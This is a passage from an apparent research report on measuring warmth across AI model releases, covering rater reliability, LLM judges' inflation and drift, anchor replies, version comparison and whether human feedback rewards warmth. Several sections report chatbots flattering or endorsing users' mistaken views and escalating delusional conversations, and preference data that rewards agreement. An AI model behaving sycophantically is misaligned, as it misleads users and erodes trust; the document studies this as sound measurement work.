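The W&C-Sent figures fit this formula quite well. Krippendorff's alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, and each half in the split-half test had about two and a half raters, so the formula predicts split-half values of 0.79, 0.71 and 0.52. These are close to the observed 0.76, 0.68 and 0.56.

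Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R)).

For sociability, with r = 0.50 and a target of 0.80, this is 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.50 × 0.20) = 4 raters.

Other material can need far more raters. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had online workers read 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A single rater's reliability was 0.30 for recommendation accuracy but only 0.15 for rapport. With about five raters, reliability for rapport reached 0.47, which Müller and colleagues class as poor. The table also includes ratings of chatbot replies from Chi and colleagues' study for "soothing" (comforting the user) and "endorsement" (agreeing with the user's account of events or moral judgement).

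| What people rated | Reliability of one rater | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, in posts | 0.60 | 3 | 6 |
| Sociability, in posts | 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| Competence, in posts | 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
| Soothing, in chatbot replies | 0.29 | 10 | 23 |
| Rapport, in film conversations | 0.15 | 23 | 51 |
| Endorsement, in chatbot replies | 0.08 | 46 | 104 |

Soothing is the closest of these to warmth in an assistant, so ten raters per reply is a more realistic plan than four. Political posts range from insults to praise, so raters can probably tell one post from another more easily than they can tell apart assistants' replies, which are nearly all friendly.

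Ten raters per reply make sense when a researcher wants to test a judge reply by reply. To compare the averages of two releases, it is better to collect more replies. Suppose the true warmth of replies has a variance of 0.3 and each rating adds error with a variance of 0.7, which gives one rater a reliability of 0.30. A researcher can afford 1,000 ratings per release:

- With ten ratings for each of 100 replies, the standard error of the average is √((0.3 + 0.7/10) / 100) = 0.06.
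- With one rating for each of 1,000 replies, it is √((0.3 + 0.7) / 1,000) = 0.03.

The second plan is twice as precise for the same money, provided that the same people rate both releases.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. In practice, a rating also contains errors that many raters share:

rating = warmth + shared error + individual error.

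Averaging over k raters divides the variance of the individual error by k but leaves the shared error unchanged. If every rater knows which reply comes from the new release and adds 0.4 points out of excitement, the average of a thousand ratings will still be 0.4 points too high. Reliability statistics won't reveal this bias, because they measure agreement between raters, and a shared error doesn't reduce agreement.

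Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, may have found a shared error of this kind. Experts and crowd workers (people paid online for short tasks) answered 21 questions about 200 conversations in which someone offered support. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the questions, and averaging the crowd's answers did not close the gap in agreement. In one conversation, the supporter said that everyone wishes things were different. Experts called this dismissive, while one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions.

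Where the experts and the crowd disagreed, it is unclear which group was right. On nine of the questions, the people who had received the support also rated it. On six of these, the crowd agreed with them more closely than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both gave generous ratings because generosity is socially desirable. But warmth is by definition an impression, so experts can't simply overrule ordinary readers about it. The best standard is a panel that resembles the assistant's users.

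Experts are more useful for judging whether a reply endorses the user's view, a judgment that depends less on how the reader feels. In Chi and colleagues' study, two clinically trained raters both found endorsement in 30 instances, but a majority of ordinary raters noticed it in only 18 of these. With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts agreed only moderately on how strong the endorsement was (0.40).

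### Where LLM judges match people

Kumar and colleagues also put their 21 questions to language models. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Median agreement was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd.

Two of the questions are especially close to warmth, and they had different results:

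| Question | Experts and model | Experts and crowd | Crowd and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply express warmth, compassion or concern? | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| How cared for would the reply make the recipient feel? | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The experts, the crowd workers and the model agreed fairly well about what the words expressed, but the crowd workers disagreed with the other two about how the recipient would feel. The wording of the questions may not be the only reason, since the crowd workers who answered the first question had an hour of training and used a simpler scale. Still, it seems safer to ask a judge how warm a reply sounds than how the user would feel.

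Chi and colleagues' study used much newer judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5. Their scores for soothing agreed with the average of two experts at 0.67 and 0.72, but with the average of ordinary raters at only 0.40 and 0.42. Part of that gap is noise, because about three ordinary people rated each reply, and their average has a reliability of only 0.55 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The rest may be because the judges had learned the experts' idea of comfort better than the public's.

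*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 comparisons of LLM judges with experts and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. LLM judges tend to agree least with human ratings where people also disagree with each other. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), agreement between a model and human raters was 0.81 for rapport but 0.60 for therapists' emotional reactions, one of the two aspects of empathy that humans agreed on least.

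*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* treats agreement between humans as the practical ceiling for an automated judge, but a judge that makes fewer errors than people do can exceed it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a language model agreed with human raters about a chatbot's flattery at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. The researchers illustrate the reason with a simpler task, deciding whether the chatbot had raised a certain point. If people are right 84% of the time and the model 93%, two people agree in about 73% of cases, and a person and the model agree in about 79%.

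### Where LLM judges fail

The most consistent failure of LLM judges is scoring empathy too high. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with psychiatrically trained raters on replies to 1,000 requests for support, using a definition of empathy that included emotional warmth. On a five-point scale, the judges scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the raters did.

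Even if such inflation were the same for every release, it would be a problem because it leaves little room at the top of the scale. Experts gave an average of 3.96 for empathy and GPT-4o gave 4.78, so a warmer release could gain at most 0.22 points from GPT-4o. *EmplifAI* (2026) found a similar problem in Japanese medical dialogues. The automated judge gave GPT's dialogues near-perfect scores, while crowd workers gave them 4.03 out of 5 for general empathy. Human and automated scores correlated for most of the other models, but not for GPT. A seven-point scale or side-by-side choices would leave more room to register increases in warmth.

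Badawi and colleagues found that automated judges ranked chatbots by empathy much as experts did, with a consistency of 0.84 to 0.91 out of 1. But the study compared only nine chatbots at a time, and the plausible values for one judge's consistency ranged from 0.33 to 0.89. Ranking nine very different models well also doesn't show that a judge can distinguish two similar releases.

Scores for single replies are less dependable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared human and automated ratings of 300 replies on five traits. Correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, even though the researchers had picked replies with widely varying scores, which tends to raise correlations. Automated judges can also miss coldness. Kumar and colleagues compared ratings from Gemini and experts of how far a supporter had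 dismissed the other person's emotions. Agreement between Gemini's ratings and the experts' was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts.

For tracking releases, the error that matters most is a judge inflating some models' scores more than others'. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but if it is real, a GPT model and a Claude model that were equally good would appear 0.18 points apart.

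### Dividing the work between people and a scorer

Chi and colleagues suggest using ordinary people to judge the experience, expert-based measures to identify specific behaviours, and language models to monitor those behaviours in large samples. A similar division of tasks would work for measuring warmth.

Human ratings have to be the standard for automated scores. When a researcher first chooses an automated judge, about ten people who resemble the assistant's users should rate each of about 200 replies without knowing their source. The judge's scores should then correlate with theirs across replies. A smaller group should hold whole conversations and rate them, because outside readers can't tell what users wanted. Trained raters should check separately for endorsement.

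The judge can then score thousands of further replies in the same language, on similar topics and of similar length. Its scores are suitable for estimating a release's average warmth, but not for deciding whether a single reply is warm. Müller and colleagues recommend treating a judge as a single rater and not as the truth, which is a good reason to average the scores of judges from several developers.

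People should recheck the judge against human ratings at every release, because a new model's writing style may change how much the judge overstates warmth. This check needs many replies but only two or three raters for each. Suppose the judge scores the new release 0.40 points higher than the old one. On 200 replies from each release, its scores exceed the human ratings by 0.50 points for the old release and 0.65 for the new one. Subtracting the 0.15-point difference reduces the estimated rise in warmth to 0.25 points.

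If the gap between the judge's and humans' scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across replies, the correction has a standard error of √(0.8²/200 + 0.8²/200) = 0.08, or a margin of about 0.16 points either way. The rise of 0.25 would still be distinguishable from zero, but a rise of 0.10 would not.

The researcher should also repeat the check whenever the judge, its prompt or the mix of questions changes. Even without a release, it is sensible to repeat it at least twice a year, because the raters' expectations can shift.

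## How can two versions be compared fairly?

To compare two versions fairly, a researcher has to ask both the same questions under the same conditions and score both sets of replies by the same standard. This is difficult because a company can change a model without changing its name, and human raters or LLM judges can change between rounds of scoring. Writing down the whole procedure before the new release comes out helps prevent anyone from later picking the analysis that shows the largest change.

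### The protocol

1. Choose the prompts, fix the share of each topic, and use the same set for every release.
2. Record the exact version, the date, the system prompt and every setting, including how long the model may reason before it answers.
3. Question both versions in the same week, alternating between them, and collect several replies to each prompt.
4. Run the old version a second time, as if it were another release, to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.
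5. Store every reply in full.
6. Remove the names of models and companies from the replies, and shuffle both versions' replies into one random order.
7. Have the same raters or the same judge score all of them in a single round.
8. Mix in the anchor replies, a fixed set of old replies that raters score again in every round.
9. Calculate the difference prompt by prompt, and report it with its uncertainty for each facet and each topic.

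The prompts should include some that call for sympathy and some that don't. A release that opens every reply with "I'm so sorry to hear that" would do well on messages about bereavement but sound out of place on questions about spreadsheets. Topic can also affect the persona itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of three open-weight models during long conversations, and all three moved away from their usual Assistant persona in discussions of therapy or the philosophy of AI.

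The second run of the old version shows how much difference to expect from chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 40 model set-ups each answered a set of questions twice, and a classifier measured the share of acceptable answers. Two runs of the same set-up typically differed by about 3 percentage points. An unchanged model also gave results up to about 3 points apart on different servers, which is a good reason to alternate between versions instead of testing them months apart.

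That study asked each question in six wordings but counted each question, not each wording, as an independent unit. Asking about leftover rice in six ways reveals little about how a model handles grief. The study also found that the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions improved precision more than a better classifier would have.

Raters may recognise a model's style even without its name, so it is worth asking them at the end to guess which replies came from the newer version. If raters or LLM judges compare replies side by side, each version should appear first half the time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that stronger LLM judges were less biased by a reply's position and length, but still biased.

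### What else can differ between versions

Even with identical prompts, several other differences can look like a change in warmth.

| Difference | How it can mislead | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Raters may react to the length rather than the manner | Report it, and also compare replies of similar length |
| Formatting | Headings and bullet points can make a kind reply look like a manual | Show replies as users see them, then rescore a sample as plain text |
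| Refusals | Refusals often sound cold, so a stricter release scores lower | Report the refusal rate, and also compare only the prompts that both versions answered |
| System prompt | New instructions can change the manner of an unchanged model | Use the same prompt for both, or report that it changed |
| Personal settings | A user may have chosen a friendlier style | Use the default settings |
| Memory | The chatbot may adapt to earlier conversations | Use new accounts and temporary chats |
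| Routing | The service may send some messages to another model | Record which model answered, if the service shows it |
| App or developer interface | The same model can behave differently in each | Test both versions in the same one |

Longer replies can unexpectedly get lower human ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people tended to prefer replies from GPT-3.5 to those from the newer GPT-4o. The researchers looked at 60 conversation turns where the scores differed and found GPT-4o's replies wordier and less engaging.

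The main result should be the uncorrected difference in warmth, because that is what users experience, with the difference between replies of similar length reported beside it. If training has taught a model to add a kind sentence to every answer, its replies are longer because they are warmer, and correcting for length would remove part of the change the researcher wants to measure.

Researchers should check very short replies before scoring them. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) tested nine models through the developer interface. GPT-5's replies had a warmth score of exactly zero and an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o. The paper treats these results as objective support for users' complaints that the personality had changed. But replies that short have almost no manner to score, and something may have gone wrong with the test. For instance, a model that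 reasons first can use up its text allowance before it starts to answer. *A Calibrated Instrument* counted such cases separately, which is safer.

A change in the refusal rate alone can change the average warmth score. In an invented example, ordinary replies from both releases score 5 and refusals score 3. The old release refuses 2% of prompts and averages 4.96, while the new one refuses 12% and averages 4.76. The new release seems 0.20 points colder, although its ordinary replies are just as warm as before. The refusal rate and the warmth of ordinary replies both matter to users, and a single average doesn't show which one changed.

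The number of turns has to match as well. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) instructed three models to be cold and followed them for 100 turns, and all three became warmer and more human-like as the conversation went on. A researcher who compared one version's opening replies with another's fiftieth replies could mistake this warming for a difference between the versions.

Personal settings have multiplied too. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Quirky" among the styles users could choose after the GPT-5.1 update. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each account keeps its own chats, memory and settings, so an employee's everyday account is a poor choice for testing.

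Whether to test the app or the developer interface depends on the question. The app shows what users get, including any hidden instructions, while the developer interface gives the researcher more control over the conditions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran the same 14 kinds of conversation in both, using versions that OpenAI provides for studying the app's behaviour. A simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and graders looked for harmful responses such as flattery and escalation. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more of the harmful behaviour in the app.

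Testing one version in the app and the other through the developer interface would have distorted the comparison. In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Through the developer interface, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly six times as much as ChatGPT-5 did in the app.

Kirgis and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's app can pass sensitive messages to a reasoning model, and that researchers cannot test this routing at scale. A change in routing could therefore alter the app's warmth in emotional conversations even if the models did not change.

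A fair comparison uses the same reasoning setting for both versions, even when the same model answers throughout. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports a test of a model fine-tuned on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its rate of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest was only 1 point below that of a copy trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points below. Nobody has shown that reasoning affects warmth in this way, but if only one version could reason, a difference in warmth would be hard to interpret.

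### Friendlier, but no more trustworthy

A fair comparison also needs a scale that works in the same way for both versions. *Position* (2025) gives the formal definition of measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Replies that are equally warm should have the same distribution of ratings, whichever version wrote them. This condition is called measurement invariance. To compare averages, a researcher needs only its weaker scalar form, in which loadings and intercepts are equal across versions.

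The invented ratings below show a common way for the items to diverge. The new release adds greetings and encouraging remarks, but its advice is the same as before.

| Item | Old release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.6 | 5.1 | +0.5 |
| Friendly | 4.8 | 5.4 | +0.6 |
| Caring | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Honest | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Sincere | 4.7 | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| Trustworthy (outside the warmth score) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

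Sociability rises by 0.53 and morality falls by 0.05, so the average rise of 0.30 across the five warmth items describes neither facet. The rating for "trustworthy" does not change, as one might expect if people trust a chatbot mainly for its competence. An accurate report would say that the release seems friendlier but no more honest or trustworthy.

If a researcher fitted a model with a single warmth factor to these ratings, "friendly" would probably fail the test of equal intercepts, because it rose by more than the other items would predict. The release may have become more sociable, or people may have begun to use the word "friendly" differently. A real change in sociability is more likely, because the sociability items "warm" and "caring" rose by about as much in the table. If "friendly" alone had risen, it would be better to report it separately and leave it out of the comparison.

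Friehs and colleagues suggest starting the test by assuming that all loadings and intercepts are equal, then relaxing one assumption at a time until the model fits. They also suggest giving each participant only some of the targets, which makes a longer list of items bearable.

Studies of other traits show that an overall score can hide changes in its components. In a pilot for *A Calibrated Instrument*, the average over seven traits did not move, although two of them had clearly shifted. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) rated 70 conversations from each of three OpenAI models on six separate qualities. Empathy hardly differed between the oldest and newest models, while one of the other scores rose by 0.79 points and another fell by 0.42.

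An invariance test, however, cannot distinguish a real rise in warmth from raters becoming more generous and adding a quarter of a point to every item. Telling the two apart requires ratings of replies whose warmth cannot have changed.

### Anchor replies

Examiners have the same problem with essays. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes the usual solution. When an exam reuses a written question, the new raters also score some answers from the first time. Those answers haven't changed, so if their scores go up, the raters have become more lenient.

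*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) lists several ways to choose which old papers to rescore, including taking equal numbers from each score level and matching the original distribution of scores. Equal numbers seem better for chatbots. Most assistants' replies are friendly, so a matched sample would contain few cold ones and could not show whether raters had changed their view of coldness.

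*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied the idea to LLM judges. People score a set of anchors once, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed, because changes to the chatbot can't affect the anchors. In 60 test runs where a different Gemini model silently replaced the judge, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the chatbot.

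Li also tested a common alternative, which compares the judge's scores with human scores after every new observation and raises an alarm when the difference is significant at the 5% level. It gave false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. A researcher who tracks warmth continuously should fix the test dates in advance or use a method designed for repeated checking.

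When raters score both releases in the same round, a change in their standards affects both about equally and mostly cancels out. Anchors matter most when the old release's scores come from an earlier round.

### A worked example

In this invented case, last year's panel scored the old release's replies to 200 prompts, and this year's panel scored the new release's replies to the same prompts. Each release answered each prompt three times. Average warmth rose from 4.70 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale, a raw rise of 0.40. Both panels also scored the same 100 anchor replies, which came from 100 other prompts, and the average for these rose by 0.25. Since the anchors' text was identical, that rise came from the raters. The estimate of warmth drift is therefore

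0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

The uncertainty takes four steps:

1. For each prompt, average the three replies from each release and subtract the old average from the new one. The 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.90, so the raw rise has a standard error of 0.90 / √200 = 0.064.
2. For each anchor, subtract last year's score from this year's. The 100 differences have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the raters' shift has a standard error of 0.60 / √100 = 0.060.
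3. The anchors come from different prompts, so the two errors are roughly independent and their squares add up. The drift has a standard error of √(0.90²/200 + 0.60²/100) = 0.087.
4. The 95% interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.087, which runs from −0.02 to 0.32.

The new release may be warmer, but the data are also compatible with no change. Two shortcuts would have led a researcher to conclude that it is warmer, because each gives an interval that excludes zero. Treating the anchor correction as exact, and so using only the first standard error, gives an interval from 0.03 to 0.27. Counting all 600 pairs of replies as independent, with a standard deviation of 1.0, gives 0.01 to 0.29.

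*A Calibrated Instrument* gives a useful planning rule: the smallest change a study will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. In this example, that is 0.24 points. Detecting a drift of 0.15 points as reliably would take about 530 prompts and 270 anchors. More replies to the same 200 prompts would hardly help, because most of the variation here is between prompts, and even unlimited replies would only reduce the first standard error from 0.064 to 0.060.

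A better option is to have this year's panel score last year's replies to all 200 prompts. The panel would have to score 600 more replies, but the comparison would need no anchor correction and would avoid an assumption that the anchors depend on. If the differences vary as much as before, the margin of error would also fall from 0.17 to 0.12.

The assumption is that raters have shifted by the same amount for the anchors as for the new replies, and it can fail in either direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new LLM judges score the same research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on a wider set, where the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set.

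Anchors should therefore resemble the replies under study in topic, length and range of warmth. Assistants' styles change, so over several years a fixed set of anchors will gradually stop resembling new replies. Each round can add some replies from the latest release, as long as enough old anchors remain to make the rounds comparable.

### When a version retires or the judge changes

Raters can score an old release again only if someone has kept its replies. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but left the API unchanged at that time. On February 10, it had updated the style of GPT-5.2 Instant without changing the model's name. Anyone comparing ChatGPT before and after either change needs replies saved beforehand.

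The archive should contain the full text of each prompt and reply, not only the scores, along with the version, date, system prompt and settings. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept only the number of correct answers in each test, so it could not compare two versions question by question. It is also wise to collect replies to more prompts than the current study needs, because a retired model can't answer new ones.

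Replacing the LLM judge breaks a series of scores in a similar way, because two judges can score the same replies differently. In an invented example, the old judge gave last year's release 5.0 and the new judge gives this year's release 5.3. The new judge gives last year's replies 5.4, so warmth has fallen by 0.1 on its scale, even though the reported scores rose by 0.3. If the old judge is still available, it should score this year's replies too. A score of 4.9 would confirm the fall, while 5.2 would mean that the direction of the change depends on the judge.

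Such overlaps are necessary because a newer judge differs unpredictably from an older one. Zhang and Yang describe three possible problems and a remedy for each.

| What changes | What happens when both judges score the same replies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point | Scores shift, but the ranking stays about the same | Correct the scores for the shift |
| The ranking | Replies change places more often than when one judge scores them twice | Rescore the archive with the new judge, or keep the old one |
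| The resolution | Most replies get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Each of these happened in their tests. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and the difference was mainly a shift in the starting point. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could have worked. After a minor update, Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, though its written comments still discussed each proposal individually. An average would not have shown that the scores had become useless.

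Zhang and Yang found that about 200 scores on a varied set of anchors were enough to tell these problems apart. The anchors should be chatbot replies, since the same Mistral update caused no such collapse when the judges reviewed code.

For warmth, it is safest to rescore the whole archive whenever the judge changes. Correcting for an average shift assumes that the change affects both releases' styles equally, which it may not. Another option is to keep an open-weight judge and never update it. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a machine translation test, treats its scores as comparable only while the anchors, judge, prompt, settings and method of combining scores stay the same.

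### How earlier studies compared versions

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison, which is now mainly of historical interest. They sent identical questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, which makes replies less random. They recorded the length of the replies and published all the replies. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for.

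*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed it had become less capable. The study had originally asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. The critics tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also objected to the programming test, which failed the June version for adding text around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

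The current version of the study includes 500 composite numbers, and the March version of GPT-4 still scores much higher than the June version. The two sides may disagree because they chose different numbers. The critics left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers in the range, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and therefore easy to recognise. Both sides found that the June version nearly always answered "composite". A warmth test with only sad messages would have the same weakness as a maths test with only primes, because it could not distinguish a model that responds to feelings from one that is sympathetic by default.

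Later studies added other safeguards. The table covers the main ones, none of which measured warmth itself.

| Study | What it compared | Safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two dated versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Same prompts and settings, published replies | Some results depended on the choice of questions and on formatting |
| *ChatLog* | ChatGPT's answers month by month and day by day | Same questions each time, stored replies | A date does not identify a version |
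| Kirgis and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in the app and through the developer interface | New accounts, temporary chats, two human graders and an LLM judge | Few conversations, and no blind grading in the app |
| Fan and colleagues | Three generations each of four open-weight model lines | Exact versions, same questions in three formats, an estimate of chance differences | No record of individual answers |
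| *A Calibrated Instrument* | Two open-weight models before and after fine-tuning | Repeated runs of the same version, paired questions, stated precision | The researcher caused the changes, so they may not resemble those between real releases |

*ChatLog* (2023) is the closest of these to an archive. It regularly recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 existing tests, so others could later score them in new ways.

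Fan and colleagues made good use of a no-change estimate, simulating what their results would look like if every generation in a line had the same underlying accuracy. In the simulation, scores differed by 2.2 percentage points on average between neighbouring generations, compared with 8.0 in the actual results. As a further check, they counted unreadable answers as wrong instead of leaving them out, and the observed average rose to 8.9.

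Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour through the developer interface reversed between August and October 2025. The August results came from SpiralBench, an earlier automated test by one of the study's authors, but the difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal, because ChatGPT-4o, a useful control, hardly changed between the same two tests. In the app, the graders pasted the messages into ChatGPT themselves, so they knew which model they were grading. The two graders' scores for single replies correlated at only 0.41, so their expectations could easily have influenced the grades.

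## Does training on human feedback reward warmth?

Human feedback makes an assistant warmer only if people prefer warmer replies, the reward model learns that preference, and training on the reward then changes how the assistant writes. Most of the evidence is about people's preferences, and it gives little support to the idea that they prefer warmth in general. In large public collections of votes, people tend to favour replies that are long, well organised and slightly more agreeable, but that score a little lower on warmth. Reward models also inherit leanings from the language models they are built from. There is little evidence on how training affects warmth itself.

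### What each link needs

To find out whether people prefer warmth, a researcher needs pairs of replies to the same question that differ in warmth but not in accuracy, length or detail. Ordinary voting data rarely contains such pairs, so a researcher who uses that data has to adjust for the other differences.

To find out whether a reward model has learned the preference, the researcher has to run the model on such pairs. The preference may be weaker or stronger in the model than in the votes.

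The last link needs a comparison of the same model before and after training on the reward, with nothing else changed. A small preference can matter a great deal here. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result of such training:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how far training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose a model writes a warm and a cool version of an answer equally often, and people choose the warm one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the warm version 0.20 points higher. With β at 1, the trained model writes the warm version 55% of the time, and with β at 10 it does so 88% of the time. If people choose the warm version only 48% of the time, training with β at 10 reduces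 its share to 31%. A slight preference in the votes could therefore make a persona much warmer or much cooler.

### Preferred replies scored lower on warmth

The main evidence against a general preference for warmth comes from Cheng and colleagues. They applied SocioT Warmth and their score for human-like tone to five collections of preference judgements. Three (SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) are for training models. The other two are votes from Chatbot Arena and ratings from PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with more than 20 language models.

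Preferred replies sounded less human than rejected replies to the same prompts. Overall, they were also less warm and more socially distant. The difference in human-like tone was largest in PRISM, where preferred replies were about 4% less human-like. That figure comes from a gap of 0.04 between the average scores, which is tiny compared with the 1.39 gap between the warm and cold texts in the invented SocioT example. With hundreds of thousands of replies, even a gap this small is statistically significant.

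The pattern varied little by topic. Greetings in PRISM were an exception, where preferred replies sounded 3% more human, but that difference could be chance. In the Arena votes, preferred replies sounded less human in all ten topics, including life advice and creative writing, although the difference for maths could be chance. Cheng and colleagues found no clear differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

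These comparisons don't separate friendliness from answer quality. In one published pair, a user asks how to make code asynchronous, and a chatbot that replies, "No problem, I can help you with that!" loses to one that lists several ways to do it. In another, a chatbot that claims to be 30 years old loses to one that says it is an AI. Voters may have rejected the losing replies because they were empty or false. If weaker chatbots also tend to be chattier, preferred replies will look less warm on average even if people like friendliness. UltraFeedback is also weak evidence of what people prefer, because its judgements come from AI.

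A user study by Cheng and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They trained a copy of one model, Llama 3 8B, to sound less human, then had people in the United States compare its replies with the original's. The study and its pilot had 492 participants. On 500 prompts where the copy's reply sounded less human, most raters preferred the copy's reply for 40% of prompts and the original's for 36%.

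That is 200 prompts against 180, a gap of 20, when ruling out chance would have taken a gap of about 38. The study is therefore compatible with a mild preference in either direction. It also tested human-like tone, not warmth, and the copy's replies gave more information in fewer words. Some participants liked the original because it was friendly and personable, while others found it too friendly or too wordy.

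### Preferred replies agreed more with the user

In an older analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of different features. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF on 23 features, including friendliness, empathy, politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A feature counted as +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were equal. They then used a regression to give each feature a weight, with the same formula as a reward model but with the weighted sum of the features in place of the difference in scores. Estimating all the weights together shows how much friendliness matters between replies that are equal on the other features, such as truthfulness and relevance.

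No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A reply that was friendlier or more empathetic, but otherwise equal, would therefore be preferred at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also helped, and agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more.

Warmth may matter more than any one of these features, because a warm reply is usually friendlier, more empathetic and more polite at once. If each of the three had a weight of 0.08, a reply with one would win 52% of the time and a reply with all three would win 56%.

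*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of choices made by crowd workers, with two other datasets to test whether people prefer replies that agree with them and whether that depends on their being right. A Gemini model graded each reply from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The table covers only conversations in which the user made a claim.

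| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Some of this preference is reasonable, because a good reply should confirm a correct claim. For valid factual claims, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in the first two datasets. The datasets differed most on mistaken claims about morality or other people. For these, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

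Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain part of this. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF workers had to imagine they had written the request. Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, recruited people in five countries. A company could therefore get a different reward for the same replies by changing the raters or their instructions.

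None of this measures warmth directly. But rewarding agreement might also raise warmth ratings, since people tend to place more moral trust in a sycophantic model.

### Votes reward length and layout more clearly than enthusiasm

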